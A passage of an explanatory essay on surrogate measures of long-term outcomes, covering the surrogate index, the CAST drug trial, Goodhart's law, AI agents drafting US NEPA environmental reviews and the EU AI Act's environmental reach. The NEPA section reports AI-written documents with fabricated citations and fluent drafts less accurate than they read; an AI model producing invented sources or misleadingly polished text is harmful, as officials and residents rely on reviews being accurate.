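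Athey and colleagues set aside the long-term results from Riverside and tried to predict them. As older records they used 13,725 people from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, ignoring who had been in the programme there. The early outcomes were employment, earnings and welfare payments. The late outcome was average employment over all nine years, which the programme actually raised by 6.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2. (The standard error measures how far an estimate typically strays by chance.)

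| Quarters of early results | Average effect so far (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

With six quarters of results, the index was close to the true effect, but with only one quarter it was far too low. Assuming that the average effect over those six quarters would continue would have given an estimate nearly twice the true effect, because the programme got people into work quickly but its advantage shrank over time.

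The test is a little easier than it sounds, because the nine-year average includes the six quarters that were already known. Those quarters account for about 2 of the 6.4 points. For the other 30 quarters, the index implies an average effect of 5.0 points, compared with an actual 5.3, which is still a very good estimate.

The index was also more precise. Its standard error after six quarters was 0.6 points, half that of the nine-year measurement, though the paper's abstract gives a reduction of 35%. People gain and lose jobs for many reasons unrelated to a programme they attended years ago, and the index leaves out this later noise. Halving the standard error by enlarging the trial would require about four times as many people. But the smaller standard error is only meaningful if the assumptions hold.

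Athey and colleagues could check their assumptions because the late outcomes in Riverside are known. With six quarters of early results, they found no sign that the treatment affected late outcomes other than through the surrogates. However, the link between early and late results was not the same in Riverside as elsewhere. Over the nine years, the employment rate in Riverside was about 1.1 percentage points lower than among people elsewhere with the same early record. This probably did little harm to the estimated effect, because a gap that is the same for treated and untreated people cancels out when one group's average is subtracted from the other's.

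Without the second assumption, the same six quarters of data would have been compatible with any effect between −18.6 and +12.4 points, so an official in 1990 would have had to trust the assumption to conclude that the programme helped at all.

*Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* (2026) reanalyses the Californian data and finds that the estimate improves when it uses more quarters of data and more kinds of early outcome. Other programmes have been harder to predict. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) tests the standard method on Job Corps, a US training programme for disadvantaged young people, and finds that it substantially underestimates the effects on work and earnings in the fourth year. Trainees earn little at first because they are in class. In ordinary records, low early earnings tend to predict low later earnings, partly because they reflect unrecorded differences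 in ability, so the method wrongly treats the trainees' low early earnings as a sign that the programme is failing.

*Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) compared the index with the measured results of nine long-running trials in development economics. The index tended to be too low there as well, so an agency that relied on it might cancel programmes whose benefits take time to appear.

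### Drugs that improved the surrogate and raised deaths

An index that underestimates a programme's effect may lead decision-makers to drop a good programme, but a surrogate can also show benefit where there is harm, or harm where there is benefit. People who have had a heart attack often have extra heartbeats, which doctors regarded as a warning sign of sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether drugs that suppress these beats save lives. It compared the drugs with a placebo only in patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed.

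NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients (8.3%) taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of 743 (3.5%) on placebo. The drugs must have endangered patients in some way that a count of extra heartbeats didn't capture. This is an example of the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate but worsens the outcome, even though a better surrogate normally goes with a better outcome.

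People can also generalize too far from such a failure, since a surrogate that fails for one group may still work for another. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a medical review, argues that doctors wrongly applied the CAST result to patients with heart conditions that the trial hadn't studied.

Suppose a forestry agency plants 1,000 seedlings per plot and wants mature trees in 30 years. In its old records, half of the seedlings alive after two years became mature trees. Its usual mix of species has 600 survivors per plot after two years, and so produces 300 mature trees. A planning program recommends a single hardy species with 800 survivors, which would produce 400 mature trees at the old 50% rate. But a beetle spreads easily through a single species, and only 30% of the survivors, or 240, mature.

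| | Usual mix | Single species | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alive after two years (surrogate) | 600 | 800 | +200 |
| Forecast of mature trees | 300 | 400 | +100 |
| Actual mature trees | 300 | 240 | −60 |

The choice of species affects the forest in a way that two-year survival doesn't show, so the second assumption fails.

The paradox can arise even without such a bypass. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how an unrecorded cause of both early and late outcomes can lead companies to overestimate a change's long-term effect. For example, people with a lot of free time may use a service more this week and also be more likely to stay for years. The index then overestimates how much extra use increases loyalty, because some of that loyalty comes from having free time. A change that increases use but annoys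 people could score well while driving them away.

### What happens when a system optimises the surrogate

The forestry agency estimated the old link from records of foresters who chose species for many reasons. A program that searches thousands of plans for the highest two-year survival will favour anything that raises survival, including methods no forester had used, such as watering the seedlings until the day of the inspection. The old records can't show what those methods do to a forest. This is an example of Goodhart's law. The wider the program's search, the more likely it is to find a plan for which the old link no longer holds.

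Online companies have met the same problem. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. One participant described a company that finds that people active after 7 days tend to be active after 60. If the company then sent everyone a notification every seventh day, activity on day 7 would rise, but for a reason that has little to do with why active people used to stay.

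Adding surrogates makes this harder. Athey and colleagues give the example of a clickbait advertisement, which attracts clicks but no purchases, and suggest also measuring how long people spend on the seller's website. But a system that optimises both measures may raise them without selling anything. A safer approach would be to keep measuring the late outcomes of the system's own decisions and use them to refit the link, although each update would have to wait for those outcomes.

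Old records can also mislead because promising early results often attract further investment, as *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) points out. If foresters fenced and thinned their best young plots, the index would attribute the growth from this care to early survival. It would then overestimate growth in new plots that don't receive the same care.

### Tests on automated decisions

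Companies that test thousands of software changes can check surrogates far more often than governments can. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, studied 1,098 changes to Netflix's personalisation algorithms that the company had tested on randomly chosen members. They used results from the first 14 days to predict an outcome's average over 63 days.

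The two measurements led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time, but a rule that never found an effect would have been right about 79% of the time, because that share of the changes had no clear effect after 63 days. (The paper reports that the index found no clear effect in 86.5% of cases, which would limit the agreement to 92.5%.) Of the changes that the index favored launching, 79% were also worth launching on the 63-day results. The index identified only 65% of the changes that were worth launching, but none of those it selected was clearly harmful.

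Zhang and colleagues argue that missing a third of the good changes is acceptable, since Netflix would need only about 53% more tests to compensate and two-week tests could allow up to four times as many. This makes sense for a company with a steady supply of small, reversible changes, but a government that chooses one energy system for the next 40 years can't make up for a mistake by running more tests.

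Netflix has since used past tests to compare rules for deciding what to launch. According to *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025), a comparison across 123 tests led the company to adopt a new early measure, which it had computed for 257 tests by the time of the paper.

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) addresses the problem of optimisation more directly, because a program used the index to learn which customers to target. From the second month, estimates based on the index were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. A program that directly optimised revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably improve on the company's existing practice. So a good index can remain reliable under some optimisation, at least over 18 months.

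The experts at the 2026 workshop mostly agreed that early and late effects rarely have opposite signs, but they described exceptions. Facebook removed some quality checks from the ranking of posts for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower and lost 0.5% of viewing time in three weeks, but had gained viewing time after three months.

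In some of these cases, a company could gain at first by using up people's trust or patience. Overfishing is similar, since a quota that is too high always increases the catch at first. Reversals may therefore be much more common in decisions about natural resources than on online platforms, and the experts' reassurance may not apply there.

Sigerson and colleagues report that companies usually stop tests with very bad early results, so few long-term records of harmful changes exist. In a 21-month test of advertising on the Pandora radio service, statistical methods that used ordinary records instead of experimental data often gave biased estimates, sometimes with the wrong sign.

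### From nine years to fifty

The horizons in these tests are short by environmental standards.

| Case | Early results | Late outcome | How well they matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix | 14 days | Average over 63 days | Usually the same conclusion |
| Customer targeting | 1 month | 18 months | Closely |
| Facebook's quality checks | 1 month | 2 years | Opposite signs |
| Job Corps | Earlier work and earnings | Fourth year | Much too low |
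| GAIN in Riverside | 18 months | Average over 9 years | Closely |

A surrogate index for a fifty-year goal would need records of the same early signs from the 1970s and of the outcome today. Such records may exist for some forests, fish stocks and groups of schoolchildren. Even then, the link between the early signs and the outcome may have changed. A tree planted in 1976 grew in a cooler climate than one planted now will, and someone who left school that year entered a very different labour market from today's.

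For many of the most serious environmental harms, no records link early signs to long-term outcomes. Nobody has observed several modern economies passing a climate threshold and recorded which early signs came before it. A decision that changes the whole atmosphere also leaves no untreated group for comparison. A few more years of data wouldn't fix either problem, and a more powerful prediction program would still lack the data to learn how early signs relate to later harm.

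The method is therefore best suited to estimating the effects of social programmes and local environmental projects over roughly a decade, where good records exist. Evaluators can also test its forecasts as results come in. A forestry agency, for example, could use two years of results to forecast the fifth year, then stop relying on the index if the forecast proves wrong. An accurate forecast for year five would still be little evidence that the index can predict the effects of a beetle that arrives in year 20.

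### Comparison groups, simulations and limits

For longer horizons, evaluators can use other methods, which answer somewhat different questions.

A long-running comparison group consists of randomly chosen people or places that stay outside the new system for years. This method doesn't rely on assumptions about surrogates, and Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces it, even for checking whether a surrogate works. Facebook would probably have missed its reversal without such a group. But those in the group go without a possible benefit, and detecting small effects requires large groups. With Riverside's numbers, a true effect of two points would have been hard to distinguish from zero. Software also changes during the test, so after two years the company is evaluating a series of systems rather than the original one. The result is still unknown until the long-term outcome occurs,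 which may be too late to prevent harm.

Simulation can estimate a plan's effects before anyone acts, and can include events that have never happened. The forestry agency could have simulated the single-species plan and seen 240 mature trees with the beetle and 400 without it. Comparing several scenarios is more useful here than a single forecast, because the agency can look for a plan that does tolerably well in all of them. But someone has to think of including the beetle, and if every scenario leaves out the same danger, their agreement is very weak evidence that a plan is safe.

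The remaining method is to monitor the system and agree in advance on limits that trigger a halt. This requires a measurable sign that comes early enough, but no forecast of the distant outcome. Google's scheduler already follows a small rule of this type when it stops shifting work for a week after two days of high demand. Stopping also proved valuable in CAST, where the organisers ended the tests of the two drugs early because they were counting deaths as well as irregular heartbeats, the surrogate by which the drugs looked successful.

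The limit has to allow for delay. Suppose a program controls how much water a town pumps from the ground, and salt water enters the wells if the water level falls below 40 metres. The level can fall by 3 metres a year, measurements are a year old when officials receive them, and switching to another supply takes two years. Officials must therefore start switching by the time the reading falls to 49 metres, and earlier if the measurements are uncertain.

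False alarms are also a problem. If each monthly check has a 5% chance of mistakenly triggering a halt, and the checks are independent, at least one false alarm within ten years is almost certain. A stricter test would reduce false alarms but react more slowly to real damage. It is important to agree on this tradeoff beforehand, because once the town depends on cheap water, its officials will have an incentive to dismiss every alarm as false.

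Halting carbon emissions can prevent further damage but can't quickly undo the warming they have already caused. A limit based on observed damage would come too late, so the limit has to apply to the emissions themselves. The people who set it must rely on a climate model. Somebody other than the system's operator should have the power to enforce it.

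## AI in the drafting of US environmental reviews

Since 1970, when the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) took effect, US federal agencies have had to forecast the environmental effects of their own projects and of many private projects that need a federal permit. The longest of these reviews fill hundreds of pages, and government researchers are testing whether language models can draft parts of them. Although the models don't decide whether a pipeline goes ahead, officials, judges and residents use the review to learn what the pipeline may do to a river over thirty years, and they can easily overlook a harm that the text leaves out.

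### A duty to study harm, but not to prevent it

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) declares a national policy of meeting the needs of "present and future generations of Americans", almost two decades before the Brundtland report used similar words. It places much more modest duties on agencies, which must take a "hard look" at likely effects and consider alternatives, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)*. But NEPA "does not mandate particular results", according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026). An agency can therefore predict that a dam will wipe out a local fish population and still approve it, unless another law forbids it.

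There are three levels of review:

- A categorical exclusion covers a type of action that normally has no significant effect, so the agency skips the detailed study.
- An environmental assessment is a shorter study for actions that probably have no significant effect, or whose significance nobody knows yet.
- An environmental impact statement is the full study, for actions with foreseeable significant effects.

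Most federal actions do not require a full environmental impact statement. *NEPA by the Numbers*, an analysis by the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group, found that agencies used categorical exclusions for 91% of energy-related federal actions. Larger solar projects were more likely than smaller ones to get a higher level of review. Software that drafts impact statements would therefore affect a small share of decisions, but that share includes many of the most consequential ones.

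An impact statement explains why a project is needed, compares it with alternatives (including doing nothing), describes the area as it is now, and predicts how the project will affect it.

### PermitAI's library of past reviews

For most of NEPA's history, agencies kept their reviews in separate archives that were hard to search. PermitAI began as a Department of Energy-funded pilot to bring these records together. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a government research centre, runs the project and describes its progress in *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* (2026). The project has released a machine-readable collection of more than 120,000 documents from over fifty years. SearchNEPA lets officials query the collection in plain language, and CommentNEPA is meant to help them process public comments.

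Such a library could improve reviews as well as speed them up. An official who has never assessed a wind farm could find out in minutes how agencies dealt with the same species of bat in earlier reviews. The law firm Saul Ewing (2025) notes that AI could also help agencies cope with rapid staff turnover.

The laboratory has tested language models on this material since at least 2024, when *Benchmarking LLMs for Environmental Review and Permitting* examined how well they answered questions about impact statements. Drafting is harder because the writer has to find relevant facts in several long documents and combine them correctly.

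### A test with 102 drafting tasks

The laboratory and OpenAI built a test for this, which *DraftNEPABench* (Acharya, Lakha and colleagues, 2026) describes. Nineteen experts with experience writing impact statements prepared 102 tasks from statements published by 19 agencies. Each task is to write one section, such as the effects of a project on groundwater. The original sections average 1,266 words and cite about six sources.

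For each task, an expert wrote detailed instructions, listed the source documents for the original section, and created a grading sheet. One task is to describe land use and scenery at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. The instructions require five paragraphs and specify what the second must cover, including how many lights the public can see at night.

The researchers tested three coding agents, which are programs that write software and can also open files, search the web and revise their own work. Claude Code ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex CLI on OpenAI's GPT-5, and Gemini CLI on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For comparison, the same three models wrote drafts without agent tools, using passages that a search program had selected from the sources.

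Each system wrote five drafts per task. The three language models then graded every draft five times by comparing it with the published section. A score of 1 means seriously flawed, 3 partially correct and 5 fully correct. Experts also graded drafts for 25 of the tasks. The table shows average scores.

| | Accuracy | Clarity | References | Structure | Overall | Experts' overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
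| Claude Code | 3.47 | 4.54 | 3.64 | 3.88 | 3.75 | 4.10 |
| Codex CLI | 2.92 | 4.20 | 3.23 | 3.52 | 3.27 | 3.19 |
| Gemini CLI | 2.62 | 3.90 | 2.37 | 3.38 | 2.90 | 3.43 |
| GPT-5 without agent tools | 1.90 | 4.11 | 3.04 | 1.63 | 2.41 | not graded |

The agents did much better than the models alone, mainly on structure and accuracy. But the judges scored every system at least one point lower on accuracy than on clarity. This is a risk because a busy official may take fluent writing as a sign that somebody has checked the facts.

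The experts' scores overstate the quality of a typical draft. To save the experts' time, Acharya and colleagues gave them only the one draft out of five that the judges scored highest for each task and agent. The experts ranked Gemini CLI above Codex CLI, but all three judges ranked Codex CLI higher. Acharya and colleagues nevertheless treat the two rankings as consistent. With 25 tasks, a difference of 0.24 points between Gemini CLI and Codex CLI could easily be due to chance, so the safest conclusion is that Claude Code did best.

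Experts found that Gemini CLI followed outlines well but put data in the wrong place, was imprecise about geography, cited sources inaccurately and used generic phrases. Codex CLI was concise but uneven. Claude Code made occasional data errors and wrote too much, but experts judged several of its drafts at least as good as the published section. These agents ran on 2025 models, and the companies have since released stronger ones, so current agents would probably score higher.

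### Hours saved on a process that takes years

OpenAI (2026) announced that agents could save 1 to 5 hours per subsection, or up to about 15% of drafting time. Acharya and colleagues measured how long the agents took, which averaged 8 to 14 minutes per draft, but did not report how long experts would need to check and correct one. Some of Codex CLI's drafts would have taken more work to fix than writing the section without AI. The 15% saving is therefore an estimate of what is possible, from a company that sells one of the agents.

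OpenAI also expects the average time to approve an infrastructure project to fall "from months to weeks". Faster drafting alone can't achieve this. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2026) puts the average time for an impact statement at four years. Even if staff spent all of that time drafting, a 15% saving would leave about 3.4 years. In practice, much of the time goes on field surveys, consultation and waiting for other agencies.

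### What agreement with an old statement leaves out

The published section serves as the answer key in this test, so a high score mostly means that a draft resembles what an agency once wrote. This sometimes conflicts with accuracy, because some published sections contained outdated regulations. The judges could mark agents down for using newer information from the web that differed from the original, even when it was useful. The researchers had told the human experts to accept newer information where appropriate.

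The choice of tasks also limits what the test can measure. Of the 100 tasks that the paper sorts by type, 53 involve only describing the area as it is now, 40 include predicting effects, and seven cover the project's purpose, its alternatives or measures to reduce harm. Only one task in the whole test is about alternatives, even though they are the part of a review most likely to improve a project, for example by moving a road away from a nesting site.

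Agents may also handle cumulative effects poorly. These are harms that build up across many projects, such as several dams on one river that each remove a little of the spawning ground. An agent that drafts one section from a supplied list of documents is unlikely to look for other dams. OpenAI acknowledges that the test provides the relevant context, and that models may not point out gaps or contradictions in their sources unless told to. In a real review, someone has to notice when a necessary document, such as a fish survey, is missing.

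The language-model judges gave the agents their highest marks for some of the sections that experts considered most laborious to write. Acharya and colleagues suggest that agents benefit from the greater structure of these tasks. But the human experts found that quality varied more in sections that required analysis and close work with data. Perhaps a language model grading with a checklist can detect a paragraph on groundwater more easily than it can assess whether the reasoning is sound.

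### Whether past predictions came true

What happened after construction would be a better standard, but few people have gone back to check. An association of US state highway officials says in *Comparing Actual Environmental Impacts of Projects with Predicted NEPA Environmental Impacts* that there is little or no information on how accurate predictions made under NEPA have been, and proposes a study of traffic growth and cumulative effects, among other things.

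The existing studies of prediction accuracy are old. In the 1980s, an audit of 239 forecasts from 29 US impact statements found few that were plainly wrong, but only 30% were clearly close to what happened. Almost as many counted as accurate mainly because they were vague. Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000) examined 865 predictions for 28 British projects. They could check 488 and judged 79% of those accurate or nearly so, or 44% of the total.

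An Australian audit was stricter because it included only testable numerical predictions. Their accuracy averaged 44%, with an average of 33% where the harm turned out worse than predicted and 53% elsewhere.

These figures aren't comparable, since a prediction rated "nearly accurate" in one study might count as inaccurate in another. Together they suggest that vague forecasts are harder to prove wrong. Hardly any result could contradict a prediction that "water quality may decline somewhat", whereas an inspector could check a prediction of 20% more sediment within five years by taking a sample. A drafting agent that learns from old statements may reproduce their vagueness along with their facts, although the experts in *DraftNEPABench* criticised generic language.

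Past reviews were weak, which is also a reason not to hold AI to a standard that people never met. Before agencies had language models that could draft a review, Singh et al. (2020) argued for more rigorous methods and for regulators with the power to enforce them.

### Invented sources in real documents

Evidence of errors outside the laboratory is still anecdotal. According to slides from a 2026 conference of the National Association of Environmental Professionals, agencies already receive AI-written documents with fabricated citations, incorrect references to regulations, and text that could describe any site. In *Phantom science*, Parsons (2026) describes a government report behind a major project that cited papers he couldn't find, all of which seemed to support the claim that the project would do no harm. Neither source names a document, so outsiders can't check these accounts or tell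 how common the problem is.

A fabricated citation is easy to catch because anyone can look it up, but it is much harder to notice that a draft omits a real study or applies a correct figure to the wrong stretch of river.

Using AI to sort public comments may also distance agencies from the public. *Audit, Alignment, and Optimization of LM-Powered Subroutines* (2025), which studies such software, cites evidence that public participation affects the outcome of reviews. It warns that people may lose trust or sue if software misinterprets or leaves out their concerns. Sorting comments is tedious, which makes such software attractive. When the Council on Environmental Quality withdrew its own NEPA regulations, it received about 108,000 submissions, of which some 90,000 were form letters and only about 457 were unique public comments. A program could sort these quickly, but it would also need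 to catch the rare letter that reports something important, such as a forgotten landfill.

### Shorter documents and tighter deadlines

Agencies are adopting these tools while under legal pressure to finish reviews sooner. A 2023 law limits environmental assessments to 75 pages and one year, and impact statements to 150 pages (300 for extraordinarily complex projects) and two years, as the law firm Bracewell (2026) summarises. Appendices don't count towards the page limits, so agencies can move material there. The Clean Air Task Force found that the limits coincided with a modest reduction in the length of reviews for energy projects.

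In May 2025 the Supreme Court ruled in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* that the agency approving a crude oil railway in Utah didn't have to study the effects of the extra drilling and refining. The court called NEPA "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock", and told lower courts to defer to agencies' reasonable choices about what to study. According to the National Law Review's *Recent Years Have Seen Major Shifts to the NEPA Landscape* (2026), most lower courts have followed the ruling closely.

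In 1978, the Council on Environmental Quality issued government-wide regulations on environmental reviews. It withdrew them in 2025, after President Trump revoked the order they were based on, and made the withdrawal final in January 2026. Agencies now write their own procedures. The president also told them in April 2025 to "make maximum use of technology" in reviews, as the law firm Beveridge & Diamond reports in *Using AI in NEPA Analysis and Permitting*.

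In June 2026 the EPA proposed new rules for its own reviews. The rules repeat the limits of the 2023 law and add that effects "should generally not be considered if they are remote in time". The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law points out in *EPA Narrows NEPA Analysis for Climate Impacts* that this gives the agency a reason to leave out the climate effects of a plant's emissions over its working life. The proposal therefore shortens the time horizon of a review. An AI agent that followed such a rule would omit the long-term harm, and a grader using the same rule would not penalize the omission.

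### The case for faster reviews

Delaying a project can also harm the environment. Suppose a solar farm would replace gas power and avoid 300,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. If its review takes four years instead of two, the delay adds 600,000 tonnes. Many projects awaiting review could also cut emissions. In the collection that the Clean Air Task Force analysed, nearly 21,000 documents concern technologies that can cut carbon emissions, and nearly 11,000 concern fossil fuels. These are counts of documents, not projects or tonnes of carbon dioxide, and faster reviews would also speed up oil pipelines. Still, anyone who cares about the climate in 2050 has a reason to want quicker decisions on power lines and solar farms.

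The old system also relied on a poor proxy. In 1978 the Council complained that the impact statement had become "an end in itself, rather than a means to making better decisions" (Holland & Hart, 2026). Agencies that feared lawsuits wrote ever longer statements, and the EPA puts the average at 661 pages. A statement of that length may protect the agency in court, but few residents will read it. Thomas (2026), a lawyer writing for regulated companies, therefore welcomes the EPA's proposal for limiting its role to what the statute and the Supreme Court require. The EPA adds that projects must still comply with laws such as the Clean Water Act.

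AI could make the shorter deadlines easier to meet without making the analysis worse. The laboratory hopes that experts will spend less time on routine text and more on difficult questions and careful checking. This is the strongest argument for the tools, because descriptions of local air quality take up experts' time and are among the sections that AI agents draft best.

An official still signs the environmental review. In May 2026, a federal court ruled on a case in which government staff had asked ChatGPT which research grants to cancel. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) explains that the court refused to let the government blame the chatbot for classifications its staff had adopted. The case concerned constitutional rights, not NEPA, but a court would probably also reject that excuse from an agency whose review cited an invented study.

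### What critics doubt

Xuereb (2026) accepts in *The Price of Speed* that many calls for faster building are sincere, but argues that the recent changes redistribute risk. A developer gains immediately from an early approval, while people living downstream bear the harm if the review missed something.

Critics can also doubt that experts will be able to use the time they save for closer study. Beveridge & Diamond describe the Interior Department's AI initiative as partly a response to staff cuts. If an agency uses the saved hours to manage with fewer biologists, or to meet a deadline that was too short, nobody studies the river more closely. An official's signature is then a weak safeguard, as a hurried adviser was in the Austrian job centres.

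Outside checks are also getting weaker. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program notes in *NEPA — Environmental Protection Agency* (2026) that the EPA's proposal would make publishing draft reviews optional. Residents and scientists could then miss the chance to spot an invented study before the decision, and afterward they would face courts that now defer more to the agency. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, similarly complained that other agencies' new procedures would reduce transparency.

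The Clean Air Task Force recommends tiered reviews, which may save time with less risk. In a tiered review, an agency studies a whole region or programme once and then examines each project more briefly. Tiered impact statements were faster than standard ones in the Task Force's data, but agencies may have chosen tiering for simpler projects, so the comparison doesn't prove that tiering saved the time. A study of a whole river basin is also better for finding cumulative effects than a separate study of each dam.

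### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Researchers could avoid waiting twenty years for results by starting with projects that finished years ago and have good monitoring records. They would give an agent only the documents that existed before approval, ask it for predictions with numbers and dates, and compare its predictions and those in the original statement with what happened. The main difficulty is that a language model's training data may include the outcome, so the best cases would be those whose monitoring data nobody has published.

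Agencies could also compare AI-assisted and ordinary drafting in current reviews by randomly assigning sections to each method. They should count all staff hours, including those spent on corrections. To test how well staff catch errors, they could plant known faults in practice documents, such as an outdated wildlife survey or the omission of a neighbouring mine, and record how many each team finds. If teams with AI found as many faults in less time, critics would have to rely on their objections to the deadlines and narrower rules. If they found fewer, the official's sign-off would be a weaker safeguard than supporters of AI assume.

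For new projects, each important prediction should include a number, a date and the name of whoever will check it. AI agents might be able to search the 120,000 documents for old predictions and restate them in a form that inspectors can test, though the inspections would still need funding.

It would be harder to find out whether reviews improve projects. The most direct method is to compare the first public draft with the project the agency approves and see which roads moved and which wetlands survived. That comparison becomes much more difficult if agencies stop publishing their drafts.

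## What the EU AI Act requires for the environment

US environmental law requires agencies to study a project's effects, whatever software they use to write the study. The European Union also regulates AI systems directly. Many regulators have issued ethics guidelines and recommendations for AI, but the EU chose binding rules, as Smuha explains in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and environmental protection is among its stated aims. The Act is therefore a good test of whether a law can regulate the goals given to an automated system.

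The Act bans a few uses of AI, and most of its duties concern systems it classes as high-risk. Companies that build general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, have separate duties. The Act uses "provider" for whoever develops a system and puts it on the market, and "deployer" for whoever uses it at work.

### Where the environment appears

| Provision | What it does | Binding or voluntary |
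|---|---|---|
| Article 1 | Names environmental protection among the Act's aims | Guides interpretation but creates no duty |
| Article 3, with Article 73 | Makes serious harm to the environment a reportable incident | Binding on providers of high-risk systems |
| Article 27 | Requires an assessment of effects on fundamental rights before use | Binding, mainly on public bodies that use high-risk systems |
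| Article 40 | Makes the European Commission request standards on resource use | Binding on the Commission, voluntary for companies |
| Annex XI | Requires a record of a general-purpose model's energy consumption | Binding on providers, except for many open-source models |
| Article 95 | Encourages codes of conduct, including on environmental sustainability | Voluntary |
| Annex III | Lists high-risk uses in eight areas | Binding, but none of the areas is the environment |

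Article 1 limits the Act's environmental reach by treating environmental protection as part of the fundamental rights in the EU's Charter. The Charter requires the EU to build a high level of environmental protection into its policies, but lawyers generally read this as an instruction to lawmakers rather than a right that a person can claim in court. Most of the Act's later duties concern risks to "health, safety or fundamental rights", so under those duties damage to a river counts only if somebody can present it as a risk to one of these.

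Under Article 46, a national authority may allow a high-risk system into use before its conformity assessment is complete if there are exceptional environmental grounds.

### A system's electricity and a system's decisions

Article 40, Annex XI and Article 95 deal mostly with the resources that AI itself consumes. Under Annex XI, the provider of a general-purpose model must record the model's known or estimated energy consumption, and may estimate it from the computing power used. The provider must give this record to the authorities on request but doesn't have to publish it. A separate annex, Annex XII, covers the information for companies building on the model (EU-OSHA, 2024). It doesn't mention energy, so a water authority that buys a system built on such a model has no right to the energy figure under that annex.

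The standards under Article 40 are meant to help companies reduce energy use, but companies do not have to follow them. By August 2028 the Commission must report on progress with the standards for general-purpose models and consider whether binding measures are needed.

The other provisions could in principle apply to the effects of a system's decisions. Annex IV, which sets out the technical file for high-risk systems, comes closest to examining an objective. The provider must describe what the system "is designed to optimise for" and explain the assumptions behind the main design choices. (Annex XI contains nearly the same phrase for general-purpose models.) This is useful because an inspector who reads the file can find out what the objective is. But the Act doesn't require anyone to defend the objective, state a time horizon or discount rate, or list the goals the objective omits.

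The assessment under Article 27 looks more promising because it comes before the system is used. The deployer must describe the people likely to be affected, the harm they might suffer, the human oversight, and what will happen if things go wrong. It must also state how long it intends to use the system, but not how long the effects might last. If a program used for three years could lower a water table for thirty, the deployer would only have to state the three years.

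The Act's incident reporting rules explicitly cover environmental harm. A provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, once a causal link to the system is at least reasonably likely. This suits a case like a valve that opens by mistake and poisons a stream, but it suits slow harm poorly. The definition requires an "incident or malfunctioning", and a program that steadily overuses a resource may be working as designed.

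### A program that sets water limits

Suppose a regional authority uses a machine-learning system to decide how much groundwater each farm, factory and town may pump every month. Its objective is to meet as much of the demand as possible over the next 12 months. Under its limits, the water table falls by 10 centimetres a year, which nobody would notice amid the changes between wet and dry seasons. After 25 years it has fallen by 2.5 metres, and a wetland that depends on it dries out.

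Annex III covers AI systems used as safety components in the supply of water, and the Act gives the example of a system that monitors water pressure. A system that decides how much water each user may pump does a different job, but under the 2024 text a lawyer could have argued that it was also a safety component, because a badly wrong limit might leave a town without drinking water.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a law of 8 July 2026 that amends the Act, makes that argument much harder to sustain. Under its recitals (the explanations at the start of an EU law), whether a system has a safety function depends on the purpose stated by the provider, which must be to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of persons or property. Systems that only optimise performance, make a service more efficient or automate a task don't qualify. Another recital gives software that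 scores applications for public permits as an example of "other AI systems", outside the high-risk class. That recital is about bias, so it doesn't settle how to classify every permit tool, but it also weakens the argument.

The water program is therefore almost certainly not high-risk. This could change if its provider described it as protection against the drinking water running out. The provider would then have to manage risks, keep the technical file, design the program for human oversight and report serious environmental harm. But Article 27 exempts critical infrastructure, which includes the water supply, so the authority wouldn't have to assess the program's effect on fundamental rights. People affected by its limits wouldn't have the Act's right to an explanation either, because of a similar exemption.

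### A program that schedules logging

The second invented system belongs to a state forestry company and chooses which stands of trees to cut in each of the next 20 years. Its objective is income from timber, discounted at 4% a year. A stand that would be worth €1 million if left for 80 years counts for about €43,000 today, so the program tends to cut early. Preventing erosion and protecting the species that live in old trees are omitted goals.

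No area in Annex III covers forestry or any other use of natural resources, so a program that schedules timber harvests isn't high-risk. It might not count as AI under the Act either. Foresters have planned harvests with ordinary mathematical optimisation for decades, and Commission guidelines from February 2025 place some long-established optimisation methods outside the Act. The Act could therefore cover a program that uses machine learning to schedule harvests and exclude one that has the same objective but uses ordinary optimisation.

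If the harvesting machine that carries out the plan uses AI to detect people and stop, that AI may be a high-risk safety component and face stricter rules. The Omnibus moves the detailed rules for such machinery into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. The AI Act does not cover the plan's choice of which hillside to harvest.

| | Water limits | Water limits, if the provider declares a safety purpose | Logging schedule |
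|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk? | Almost certainly not | Probably | No |
| Must anyone record the objective? | No | Yes | No |
| Must anyone justify it? | No | No | No |
| Must anyone examine the horizon? | No | No | No |
| Must anyone look for omitted goals? | No | Only risks to health, safety or fundamental rights | No |
| Must the provider report serious environmental harm? | No | Yes | No |

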